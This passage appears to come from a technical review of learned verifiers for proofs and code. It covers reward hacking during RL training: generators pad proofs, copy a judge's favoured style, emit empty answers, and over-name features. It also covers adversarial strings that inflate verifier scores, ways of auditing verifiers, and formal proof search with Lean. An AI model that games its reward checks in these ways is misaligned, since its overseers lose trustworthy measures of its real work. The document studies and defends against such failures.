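MiniMax describes how training against a learned verifier went wrong when it trained M2, the predecessor of M3, to write proofs. A single judge set the reward by grading each proof against a marking scheme. The training scores seemed to improve steadily, so the company rescored the proofs with an independent scorer. It counted as false positives the proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training and at most 0.3 from the independent scorer. The share of such proofs rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training.

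The visible text of the proofs also grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. MiniMax attributes this to the judge, because a longer text is more likely to cover the keywords of the marking scheme. Numbered step headings and verification sections spread to 70–80% of the proofs. One standard opening phrase fell from about 80% of proofs to 10%, while another rose from 10% to 90%. At the hardest steps, the generator often claimed the result without deriving it. Human readers could easily spot these gaps, but the judge sometimes gave such proofs high scores.

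A long proof with tidy headings can still be correct, so these changes are only warning signs. The growing disagreement between the two scorers is stronger evidence. MiniMax concludes that the generator had learned to write in the style the judge scored highly and was not really getting better at mathematics. MiniMax doesn't report what the independent scorer was or how the share of correct proofs changed, so M2 may also have made some real progress.

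The drift was gradual, and testing the judge on a fixed set of old proofs would have missed it. MiniMax later built a dashboard that tracks nine signals during training, including text length, repeated templates, unproved assertions and the gap between training and evaluation scores.

### How much of a reward is style

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME. The only reward was the score of a step-level verifier of the same size from the company Skywork. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. When the model's answers were rephrased, 43% of the reward gain disappeared.

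To find out what the verifier was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it was not necessarily a gain in mathematical ability, because accuracy hardly changed. The problems were far too hard for such a small model, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. With easier problems, the share due to style might be smaller.

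Before any training, rewording ordinary solutions changed the verifiers' scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so this test gave no warning of the failures that training exposed. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings that raise a verifier's score when added to a wrong solution. The best string raised the small Skywork verifier's score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the method failed against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, which would have wrongly suggested that the Qwen verifier was safe to train against. When they trained a generator against it, the generator's reward reached the maximum within 100 updates and its accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with the same introductory sentence. This verifier scores a solution by its worst step, and a text with no mathematical claims contains no wrong step.

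*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a 7-billion-parameter generator. Training against a supervised step-level verifier broke down around iteration 30, when the generator began to give empty or very short answers. Training against a verifier built with the paper's unsupervised method lasted substantially longer. The generator also hacked a third verifier, trained in the supervised way on the unsupervised verifier's labels, by writing its whole solution as a single long step. A generator can exploit step scores in a way it can't exploit a score for the whole solution, because it can control how many steps there are to judge.

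### The four-layer reward for M3

MiniMax redesigned the reward for M3 to leave the generator fewer ways to gain from style. Each proof passes through four layers:

1. Fixed rules give a reward of zero to abnormal outputs, such as extremely long ones, without running a judge.
2. A model rewrites the proof into a standard format, so that headings and phrasing have less effect on the score.
3. Three judges score the rewritten proof. They combine two models with two ways of judging, one that uses a marking scheme and one in which the judge has to find the errors unaided.
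4. The lowest of the scores becomes the reward.

Taking the lowest score is called pessimistic aggregation. If each judge accepted 20% of wrong proofs and 90% of correct ones, and their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.8% of wrong proofs and 73% of correct ones. Real judges share many errors, as Grayzel's three open models did, so more wrong proofs would get through. Using different models and ways of judging should reduce this overlap but won't eliminate it. The rewriting step is also risky because a model that tidies a proof may fill a gap in it.

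M3's reward is a continuous score, so dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify noise in the judges' scores. Four proofs that score 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 get the same advantages as four that score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. MiniMax therefore discards any group whose scores barely differ.

The company's main conclusion is that keeping false positives low matters more for stable training than average accuracy does. This fits the M2 failure, but the company bases it on experience rather than a controlled comparison. It reports no run with one layer removed and no false positive rate for M3 to compare with the 8.0%. The extra judging also slowed training noticeably.

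### Random errors

Some experiments suggest that a verifier can be wrong quite often without much harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with corrupted rewards. They reversed every test result for a whole group of programs with a chosen probability, then evaluated the trained model on the true tests.

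| Groups reversed | Loss in final test score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5–20% | less than 1 |
| 25% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.0 |
| 40% or more | substantial |

The validation set has only 90 problems, and the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, for example, the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training tolerates this kind of noise because reversing a group's rewards exactly reverses its advantages. If the probability of a reversal is p, the average advantage is

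(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With a reversal probability of p = 0.2, the signal is 60% as strong as without noise, but it still points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues redrew the reversals each time a problem came up, so the errors averaged out over training. Noise applied to individual programs did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a rate of 10%.

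The argument applies to any verifier whose errors depend only on whether a candidate is correct. If it accepts a share t of correct candidates and a share f of wrong ones, subtracting the group mean cancels f and scales the signal by t − f. In a theoretical analysis that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Rad and colleagues predict that training slows as t − f shrinks, stops when it reaches zero, and makes the generator worse when it is negative.

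Selection and training therefore require different things of a verifier. Precision in selection depends on the ratio t/f, which favours a strict verifier with t = 0.60 and f = 0.01 over a lenient one with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. But the difference t − f is 0.59 for the strict verifier and 0.90 for the lenient one, so by this formula the lenient one would be better for training. MiniMax's rule favours the strict verifier instead, because the rule addresses errors that a generator can learn to cause.

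### Errors that a generator can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than its error rate. They describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature. With one such feature, the generator's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. With another, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A verifier that accepted the feature only half the time did no such harm, because it rewarded the feature too weakly. The generator has to produce the feature by chance before training can reinforce it, so a stronger generator may learn to exploit a fault that a weaker one would not find.

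Errors can also be systematic without being exploitable. Zhu and Kang, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, replaced answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. The generator couldn't influence which keys were wrong, and the damage grew steadily with their number, from 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Papers disagree about whether noisy rewards are harmless or destructive because they studied different kinds of error.

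Plesner and colleagues had mixed results when they replaced the test runner with a learned judge, a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the generator peaked early at 0.704 and then declined while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in more than their error rates. Plesner and colleagues make no claim about persistent errors.

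### Seven ways to degrade an exact verifier

It is usually hard to tell what a flawed verifier has taught a generator, because nobody knows the true reward of each output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward. An access-control policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all to work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards naming all of those features and no others.

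The researchers then degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 updates. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. Training with the exact verifier raised the model's true score from 0.731 to 0.871 on average.

| Degraded verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
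|---|---|---|
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Checks whether the named features are enough to force the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks whether the true causes are named, but ignores extra features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.04, 0.14, 0.31 | 0.82, 0.68 and 0.65, 0.64 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
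| Uses an outdated policy that lacks one rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| A language model reads the explanation | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Two scores separated by a comma or "and" for the same setting come from separate runs.

The two verifiers that ignore extra features led to reward hacking. Naming more features never lowers the scores they give, so the generator learned to pad its explanations. Under the verifier that checks whether the features force the decision, the average number of named features rose from between five and six to about eight. One explanation named eight features when three had determined the decision. At the end, the verifier's score on new policies was 0.940, but the true score had fallen. This resembles M2's longer proofs, which covered more of the marking scheme.

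The verifier that checks only the decision failed in a different way. The model nearly always got the decision right, so every explanation in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. The outdated policy and the blurred features did little harm, because the verifiers affected by them still ranked explanations in almost the right order.

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, with pessimistic ones. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the generator, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. An optimistic error can reward a bad habit that the generator can adopt, while a pessimistic error mostly fails to reward good work. This supports MiniMax's preference for strict judges.

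The size of the effect is much less certain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the verifier that checks whether the features are enough did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The optimistic verifiers were again more harmful, by a factor of 3.2 (plausible range 1.0 to 10.5). These results all concern short explanations by small models, so applying them to proofs is an inference.

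### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

A test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such persistent errors affect training and registered the main predictions before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 updates on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one copy with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and used the extra tests to score both copies on new tasks.

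With the original tests, 8.82% of the rewarded attempts were false positives, meaning that they passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives using written rules and found that 47.57% contained wrong code (plausible range 36% to 61%), which is about 4% of all rewarded attempts. The estimated share of false positives with wrong code was initially 68.84%, but it fell as the audit traced more of the failures to faults in the extra tests.

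The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the model trained with the stronger tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

Zhang argues that the weak tests let through mistakes the model was already making, and that training on them did not introduce new ones. The false-positive rate reached its long-run level within the first updates and didn't grow, even in separate 800-update runs with two other models. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks where the problem persisted. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the generator had not settled on a single trick.

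The pass-or-fail reward helps explain this. In the three-group example, overrated proofs take over because they score higher than correct ones. With tests, a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favour it over the correct one when both appear in a group. The danger is in groups where every passing program is wrong, which made up 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model.

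Zhang used small models, short tasks and brief runs, and makes no claims beyond that scale. A stronger generator might find faults in the tests that these models missed.

Another part of the study suggests that a learned judge would not be a complete safeguard. Zhang asked leading models to tell false positives from correct programs without running them, and measured how often they rated the correct one higher. On programs by the small models, GPT-5.6 did so 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. On its own false positives, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another leading model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on DeepSeek's programs, so the mistakes themselves seem harder to detect. This analysis was exploratory and covered only two models' programs.

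### Auditing a verifier before training

Zhang also tested an audit that uses little compute to find weak tests before training. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each task, and the audit measures what share of the programs that pass the original tests fail a second, stricter test suite. This share predicted which tasks would produce false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of all false positives. The audit works only if a stricter suite is available, and it can miss a fault that the untrained model rarely triggers.

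An auditor can also test a checker on deliberately wrong answers. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated such answers to simple tasks and ran them through pairs of checkers, one loose and one strict. The loose code checker, which had typical programming flaws built in, accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict one accepted none. Adding the checks one at a time showed which flaw mattered most. Hidden tests and exact comparison of return values were enough to remove every false positive in the code examples.

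Ray then ran a simple search that kept whatever earned a high reward. Against the loose mathematics checker, the search reached an average reward of 0.967 with only 15.4% of its answers correct by the strict standard. An existing open-source mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's standard counts as wrong. A stricter alternative accepted none of them, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for the first checker. The tasks were tiny and the worst flaws were planted, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about verifiers in actual use.

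Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a learned verifier's selection error, checking whether the verifier is optimistic, and running a short trial to see how often all the rewards in a group are equal. In their experiments, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow, but they had an exact standard to measure against, which a developer of a proof verifier lacks. Tiwari and colleagues go further and recommend training a generator against the verifier as a stress test before the verifier is used, since their own static tests missed the worst failure.

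A judge retrained to fix weaknesses found in an audit can still be fooled in other ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Li and colleagues retrained a judge on inputs known to fool it. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

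Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and logging a trusted score beside the reward. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect verifier for every tenth update let a stalled run improve slowly, but preventing a collapse required one at every second update. For programs, a larger test suite can provide the trusted score with moderate effort. For written proofs, the score has to come from expert graders or from another model, which may have blind spots of its own.

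## Learned rankers inside formal proof search

A learned scorer's mistakes do less damage when a formal checker must approve the final proof. In the three-group example, best-of-1,000 returned an overrated wrong proof 63% of the time. If the candidates were Lean proofs, the system could send them to the kernel in order of score until one passed. The kernel would reject the overrated proofs and accept the next candidate. Since each pool contains one overrated proof on average, these mistakes would add an average of one kernel check.

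Formal proof search relies on this division of labour. A learned model decides only what to try next, and the checker decides what counts as a proof. A ranking error wastes time, and the system misses a proof if its time runs out, but the error can't by itself make the checker accept a false theorem. (This assumes that the formal statement means what its author intended and that the checker has no faults.)

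### One search, step by step

Lean users usually build proofs out of tactics, which are commands that change the proof state. The proof state lists the open goals and the available assumptions. A tactic can close a goal, replace it with another, or split it into several subgoals that all need proofs.

A search program grows a tree of proof states. A policy model proposes tactics for a state, and Lean runs them. A value function, also called a critic, then scores each new state. Best-first search expands the open state with the highest score.

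Take the theorem from earlier, that the sum of two odd integers a and b is even. The values below are invented.

| Expansion | Open goal | Proposed tactic | Lean's response | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Even (a + b)` | `omega` | Error | |
| 1 | `Even (a + b)` | `apply Even.add` | New goals `Even a` and `Even b` | 0.64 |
| 1 | `Even (a + b)` | `obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha` | Adds a = 2j + 1 | 0.55 |
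| 2 | `Even a` | `exact ha` | Error | |
| 2 | `Even a` | `omega` | Error | |
| 3 | `Even (a + b)`, with j | `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb` | Adds b = 2k + 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | `Even (a + b)`, with j and k | `exact ⟨j + k + 1, by omega⟩` | No goals left | |

The tactic `apply Even.add` uses the fact that two even numbers have an even sum. Lean accepts the step because this fact fits the goal, but the search must then prove that an odd number is even. The value function scored that state too high, so the search used its second expansion on it. After Lean rejected every proposal there, the search returned to the other branch and finished. With a limit of three expansions, it would have ended without a proof.

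Tactics can also produce faulty proofs, so systems add a final check. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, runs the standard Lean program on a file containing the finished proof and confirms that it uses only the three axioms commonly accepted in Lean.

### Learning which goals are provable

The simplest ranking uses the policy alone. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes GPT-f, an OpenAI prover for Metamath, a formal system whose only rule is substitution. GPT-f ranked each goal by the sum of the log-probabilities of the tactics that led to it. Every extra step lowers this sum, so the search favoured shallow goals and tended to go through the tree level by level. Each search expanded up to 128 goals and sampled 32 tactics per goal.

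Polu and Sutskever then trained a value function on the results of past searches. They labelled each goal "P" if the search had proved it and "N" if not, and the model learned to predict the letter. A goal's score is its predicted probability of P multiplied by those of its sibling subgoals, because a proof needs all of them. The search then used these scores to find new proofs, which supplied the next round of training data.

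| Model size | Before retraining | Two rounds, policy only | Two rounds, policy and value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.8% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| 700 million parameters | 42.6% | 43.2% | 47.2% |

On about 1,000 held-out theorems, the value function added 2.4 percentage points to the smaller model's score and 4.1 to the larger one's. For comparison, doubling the number of searches per theorem from two to four added 4.4 points to the score of the larger model's final version.

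An N means only that the search failed to prove the goal, which may still be true and provable. The value function therefore predicts which goals this prover can prove with this budget, much as the automatic step labels in *Math-Shepherd* measured whether a second model could still reach the right answer.

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) gave the critic a larger role in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. Their search, developed at Meta, borrows from AlphaZero, the game-playing system, but two differences between proofs and board games affect ranking. A prover has to close every subgoal and can't just pursue one promising line as a player can. A single bad tactic can also leave an unprovable goal, while a weak chess move rarely loses the game at once.

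Each round of the search therefore selects a partial proof that has a tactic for every subgoal except those the search has not yet expanded. It expands these, then assigns 1 to each solved goal, 0 to each goal where Lean rejected every proposed tactic, and the critic's estimate to the rest. A parent's value is the product of its children's values, and the search averages these values for each tactic over all its visits. The search relies mostly on the policy's probability for a tactic it has rarely tried, and mostly on the average value once it has tried the tactic often.

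Multiplying the values assumes that the subgoals are independent. In the example above, two subgoals with values of 0.8 each give 0.64. But `Even a` and `Even b` are false for the same reason, and if two subgoals are always either both true or both false, the correct value is 0.8.

Hypertree search proved 65.4% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f. The two systems differ in more than their critics, so the gain can't be credited to better ranking alone. Online training on the theorems it had not yet proved raised the figure to 82.6%. This training is possible because a formal checker can verify a proof without a reference proof. However, the 82.6% figure doesn't measure performance on theorems the model has never attempted.

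OpenAI also retrained an early Lean prover on the prover's own newly found proofs over eight rounds, starting from statements of varied difficulty. It reached 41.2% on miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated competition problems, where the previous best was 29.3%.

### AlphaProof's estimate of the steps left

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters and two outputs. The policy proposes tactics, and the value estimates how many more tactics the proof needs, rather than the chance that the goal is provable. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a state five tactics from a finished proof has a value of −5.

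When a tactic splits a goal, the value is that of the longest branch. Two subgoals that need three and seven tactics give −7, not −10. Hubert and colleagues note that this encourages splits into subgoals of similar difficulty. The search also tries the hardest unproved subgoal first, which avoids wasting effort on easy subgoals when it may not be able to prove the hard one.

To compare tactics, the search converts a value V into a score between 0 and 1:

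Q = γ^(−V − 1)

Here γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic with V = −1 would score 1, one with V = −5 would score 0.66 and one with V = −10 would score 0.39. The search adds a bonus for tactics to which the policy assigns high probability and which the search has rarely visited.

Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
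2. It trained on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics. These proofs also gave the value output its first examples of how many steps remained.
3. In reinforcement learning, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove statements from a set of about 80 million, which a language model had translated into Lean from about 1 million problems. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the proofs and disproofs that passed.

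AlphaProof's third stage discards failed attempts, so its value function learns only from states on a path to a verified proof or disproof. These states are at varying distances from the end of that path. GPT-f's value function, by contrast, also learned from goals its search couldn't prove.

A better network needs less search. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of historical International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. Training improved the policy and the value estimates together, so this result doesn't show how much the value estimates contributed.

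| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A TPU is one of Google's AI chips. Searching 360 times longer added 10 to 12 points. In the last row, AlphaProof retrained its network on hundreds of thousands of variants of each hard problem, which took about a thousand times as much computation as the longer search and added another 15 to 17 points. The retrained network solved some of the hardest problems that the longer search with a fixed network had not.

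### Searching without a critic

Some recent systems still rank states by the policy's probabilities, as GPT-f first did. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, do so for theorems about seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs in Isabelle. They divide the total log-probability by the length of the path so that long proofs aren't at a disadvantage. For example, a two-step path with probability 0.3 per step has a total of −2.41, and a five-step path with probability 0.6 per step has a total of −2.55. The short path ranks higher by total, but the long path ranks higher by average per step.

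Their system also removes bad states with tools that search for counterexamples. Unlike a low score from a critic, a counterexample proves that a state is bad. In the Lean example, such a tool would try a = 1, find that an odd number need not be even, and delete the state that the value function had overrated.

For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the language model proposed 8,445 steps. Filters removed the 44.2% that led to duplicate states and then the 52.3% of the remaining states that had counterexamples, which left about a quarter to rank.

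With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the system proved 77.6% of the theorems in three evaluation sets. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, proved 40.3% on its own. When the system's search fails, it also uses the ranking to call Sledgehammer on the 16 highest-ranked states. The system's success rate fell to about 20% on theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

Other researchers are still building trained critics. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Leibniz to score intermediate reasoning steps in Lean. Leibniz writes a critique with a whole-number score, and the system computes a finer score by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. Ji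 and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the distortion from rounding. A finer score would help a search choose between states that otherwise tie, but the reduced distortion does not yet show that the search finds more proofs.

### Choosing which error to repair

Program verifiers such as Verus, which checks Rust programs against specifications, often report several errors at once. A repair system has to pick one to work on, and existing systems do so using a fixed list of priorities. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to choose.

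In one of their examples, a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n. Verus reports that a loop invariant, a fact that must hold after every pass through the loop, may fail, and that the addition may overflow. Repairing the overflow first, as the fixed list requires, leaves the program unverified after five repairs. Repairing the invariant first leads to a verified program, also after five repairs. At three later states on that path, Verus reports the same two kinds of error. The path repairs one kind at the first two states and the other kind at the third, so no fixed order would have found it.

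To get training data, Jiang and colleagues tried choosing each reported kind of error at each state and recorded where the choice led. They preferred paths that ended in a verified program, then shorter paths, and then paths that proved more of the program's obligations. The ranker learned to imitate the preferred paths and to score them above the others.

On 1,270 stored test cases, the fixed list verified 185 programs and the learned ranker verified 194. The ranker verified 12 programs that the fixed list missed and missed 3 that the fixed list verified, without extra calls to Verus or to the repair model. A perfect choice among the recorded paths would have verified 200 programs, so the ranker achieved a net gain of 9 out of a possible 15.

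The small ceiling limits how much any ranker could gain here. The fixed list had a choice between kinds of error in only 22% of the study's 3,224 cases. The test also replayed stored repairs, so a live system could behave differently. The same program can appear in several cases, so the 12 gains against 3 losses are weaker evidence than they would be if the cases were independent.

### Whole proofs and Lean's error messages

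The early provers needed a ranker because their models wrote one step at a time and most steps did not lead to a proof. Current language models can write a whole Lean proof, read the errors and try again. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured what a critic adds in this setting, using two inexpensive general models without further training.

VERITAS first samples five complete proofs and stops if Lean accepts one. If all five fail, it keeps the Lean-verified steps before each error and adds the remaining goal to a search tree as a new state. The language model then tries to finish the proof from one of these states, with Lean's earlier error messages in its prompt. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, estimates the chance of finishing the proof from each state. After the first five attempts, it also selects either two or ten rounds of search for the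 theorem.

One problem asks for a proof that any number above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. All five initial proofs failed at the same point, the claim that the cube root is less than 4 when the number is below 64. Lean had confirmed the five steps before that claim. Starting from those steps, the model proved the claim by a different argument in the first round of search, and Lean accepted the whole proof.

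The table gives the number of theorems proved out of the 244 in miniF2F's test set. Costs are for the search after the five initial attempts.

| Method | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Search cost | GPT-6 Luna | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 175 (71.7%) | – | 149 (61.1%) | – |
| Drafting without Lean's feedback | 177 | $1.87 | 153 | $2.69 |
| One tactic at a time, with feedback and no critic | 209 | $2.32 | 193 | $3.47 |
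| VERITAS without error messages | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |
| VERITAS without its critic | 213 | $1.08 | 207 | $1.72 |
| VERITAS | 212 (86.9%) | $0.77 | 202 (82.8%) | $1.36 |

VERITAS gains 15 to 22 points over best-of-5, but it also uses more compute on every theorem that the first five attempts leave unproved. The extra compute alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because six more rounds of drafting without Lean's feedback added only two to four theorems.

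The critic doesn't explain the gain either. Removing it let the search prove one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna, but raised the search's cost by 41% and 26%, respectively. Three full runs of VERITAS differed by at most two theorems, so the one-theorem difference is within the noise, but the five-theorem difference probably isn't. On these figures, the critic saved about 31 cents for the one theorem lost with Haiku and about 7 cents for each of the five lost with Luna. The search in VERITAS cost only 2 to 3 cents per theorem proved, so the critic was cutting the part of the search where each theorem cost more. Someone who needs a particular theorem proved would gladly pay 7 cents for it, so they would do better without the critic.

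The critic's estimates were still informative. Among theorems to which it gave less than a 10% chance, the search proved two of 23 with Haiku and one of 29 with Luna, compared with 25 of 35 and 35 of 49 for the rest. Across the two runs, the critic also judged theorems false as stated 21 times. The search proved one of those theorems anyway, and the critic's opinion did not affect whether Lean accepted the proof.

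The critic was prompted, and Acharya and colleagues suggest training one as future work. A critic that guides the search well could matter more on harder problems. On 55 combinatorics problems, VERITAS with Haiku proved 17 and left 38 unproved, while best-of-5 proved 10.

Tan's (2026) MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a Lean system that splits a problem into subgoals and uses a language model as a progress evaluator to stop stalled attempts. On a pilot set, the full system had a pass rate of 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for plain repair. The 69.2% reflects the splitting and the repair tools as well as the evaluator. Results were weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, and Tan says the system still needs better progress evaluation, among other things.

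### When a ranker pays for itself

Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, put the trade-off into a formula. They score a run by

1 − λC if it proves the theorem, and −λC if it doesn't,

where C is the total cost and λ sets how much a dollar matters. A ranker is worth having when the waste it prevents exceeds its own cost.

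CoCo-Prover, a system by Yao and colleagues, proves theorems about programs in Lean. A fixed procedure lists the goals that are ready to work on. A language model then chooses a group of goals, a method and an amount of reasoning effort. The methods range from automatic tactics, which need no model call, to proposing a helper lemma. A helper lemma may take the least computation if several goals can use it. Yao and colleagues contrast their system with Goedel-Code-Prover, which breaks down each verification task in isolation.

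CoCo-Prover matched or beat every rival's success rate on five benchmarks and cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest rival, though typical savings may be smaller. Like the critic in VERITAS, its chooser is a prompted language model, and many of the options it ranks are ways to spend effort.

The time lost to a wrong guess also depends on the checker. VERITAS puts all the candidates from one expansion into a single file, so Lean loads its library once and checks them together, and a bad candidate adds little time. But in one part of seL4, He and colleagues found that a single proof step took Isabelle more than a minute until they stored intermediate results. A ranker that avoids a few dozen such steps saves half an hour per theorem.

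## What a formal check settles and what it leaves open

Formal provers write their candidates in Lean, but most proofs that learned verifiers rank are in ordinary language. The top-ranked proof must be translated before Lean can check it. This translation is called autoformalization when a language model does it. Lean's kernel checks only the translation, not the original text.

### Checking the top-ranked proof

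Take c2, the faulty proof that the sum of two odd integers is even. The learned verifier ranked it first although it uses the same k for both numbers. A faithful translation keeps that mistake:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Int) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  have hb' : b = 2 * k + 1 := by omega
  exact ⟨2 * k + 1, by omega⟩
```

Lean reports an error on the third line because nothing connects b to the k that came from a. A translation of the correct proof, c3, takes a separate number from each assumption and passes. The system can therefore discard c2 and return c3.

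Lean's response is not always this easy to interpret.

| Lean's response | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the file, with standard axioms only | The statement, as written in Lean, has a valid proof | Whether the statement means what its author intended, and whether the Lean proof follows the original |
| Accepts the file with a warning about `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof | The rest works if the skipped step holds | Whether the skipped step holds |
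| Error in the statement | Nothing about the proof | Everything |
| Error or time-out at a step of the proof | These commands do not prove this step | Whether the step is true |
| Accepts a proof of the opposite statement | The statement, as written in Lean, is false | Whether the theorem or its translation is at fault |

An error at a step is the hardest response to interpret, because the proof may still be correct. If the translator of c3 had written `simp` instead of `omega` on the last line, Lean would have rejected a correct proof because `simp` is the wrong command for that step. Errors also occur when translators cite library facts that don't exist, leave out a variable's type, or need theory that nobody has yet written in Lean.

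Such failures are common. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) had seven models translate the reference proofs of 244 competition problems from miniF2F and 500 from MATH-500 into Lean. Even for the most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Lean accepted only 46.3% of the miniF2F translations and 58.0% of the MATH-500 translations.

Suppose that half of the proofs a learned verifier ranks first are correct, and that a translator turns half of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones into proofs that Lean accepts. If the translator fails on a proof, the chance that the proof is correct falls only from 50% to 33%.

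### Translators that correct the proof

Wrong proofs can pass a formal check because translators often repair the mistakes they are supposed to carry over. Gui and colleagues tested this by making one small change to each proof. For example, they might change the 14 to 16 in a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and then to x = 7. A faithful translation would then have to contain the false step 2x = 16.

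The researchers made 241 such number changes in the miniF2F proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the change in three of its translations and restored the original number in 70. In the other 168, neither number appeared where it should, often because a single automatic command had finished the proof without writing it out. ProofBridge, a model trained to translate proofs, did better but still restored the original number in 61% of the translations where the researchers could tell which number it had used. In one case, the altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge wrote 2² in Lean.

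Gui and colleagues also deleted the justification of a step but kept its conclusion. On miniF2F, every model filled the gap in more than half of the translations where the researchers could tell whether it had.

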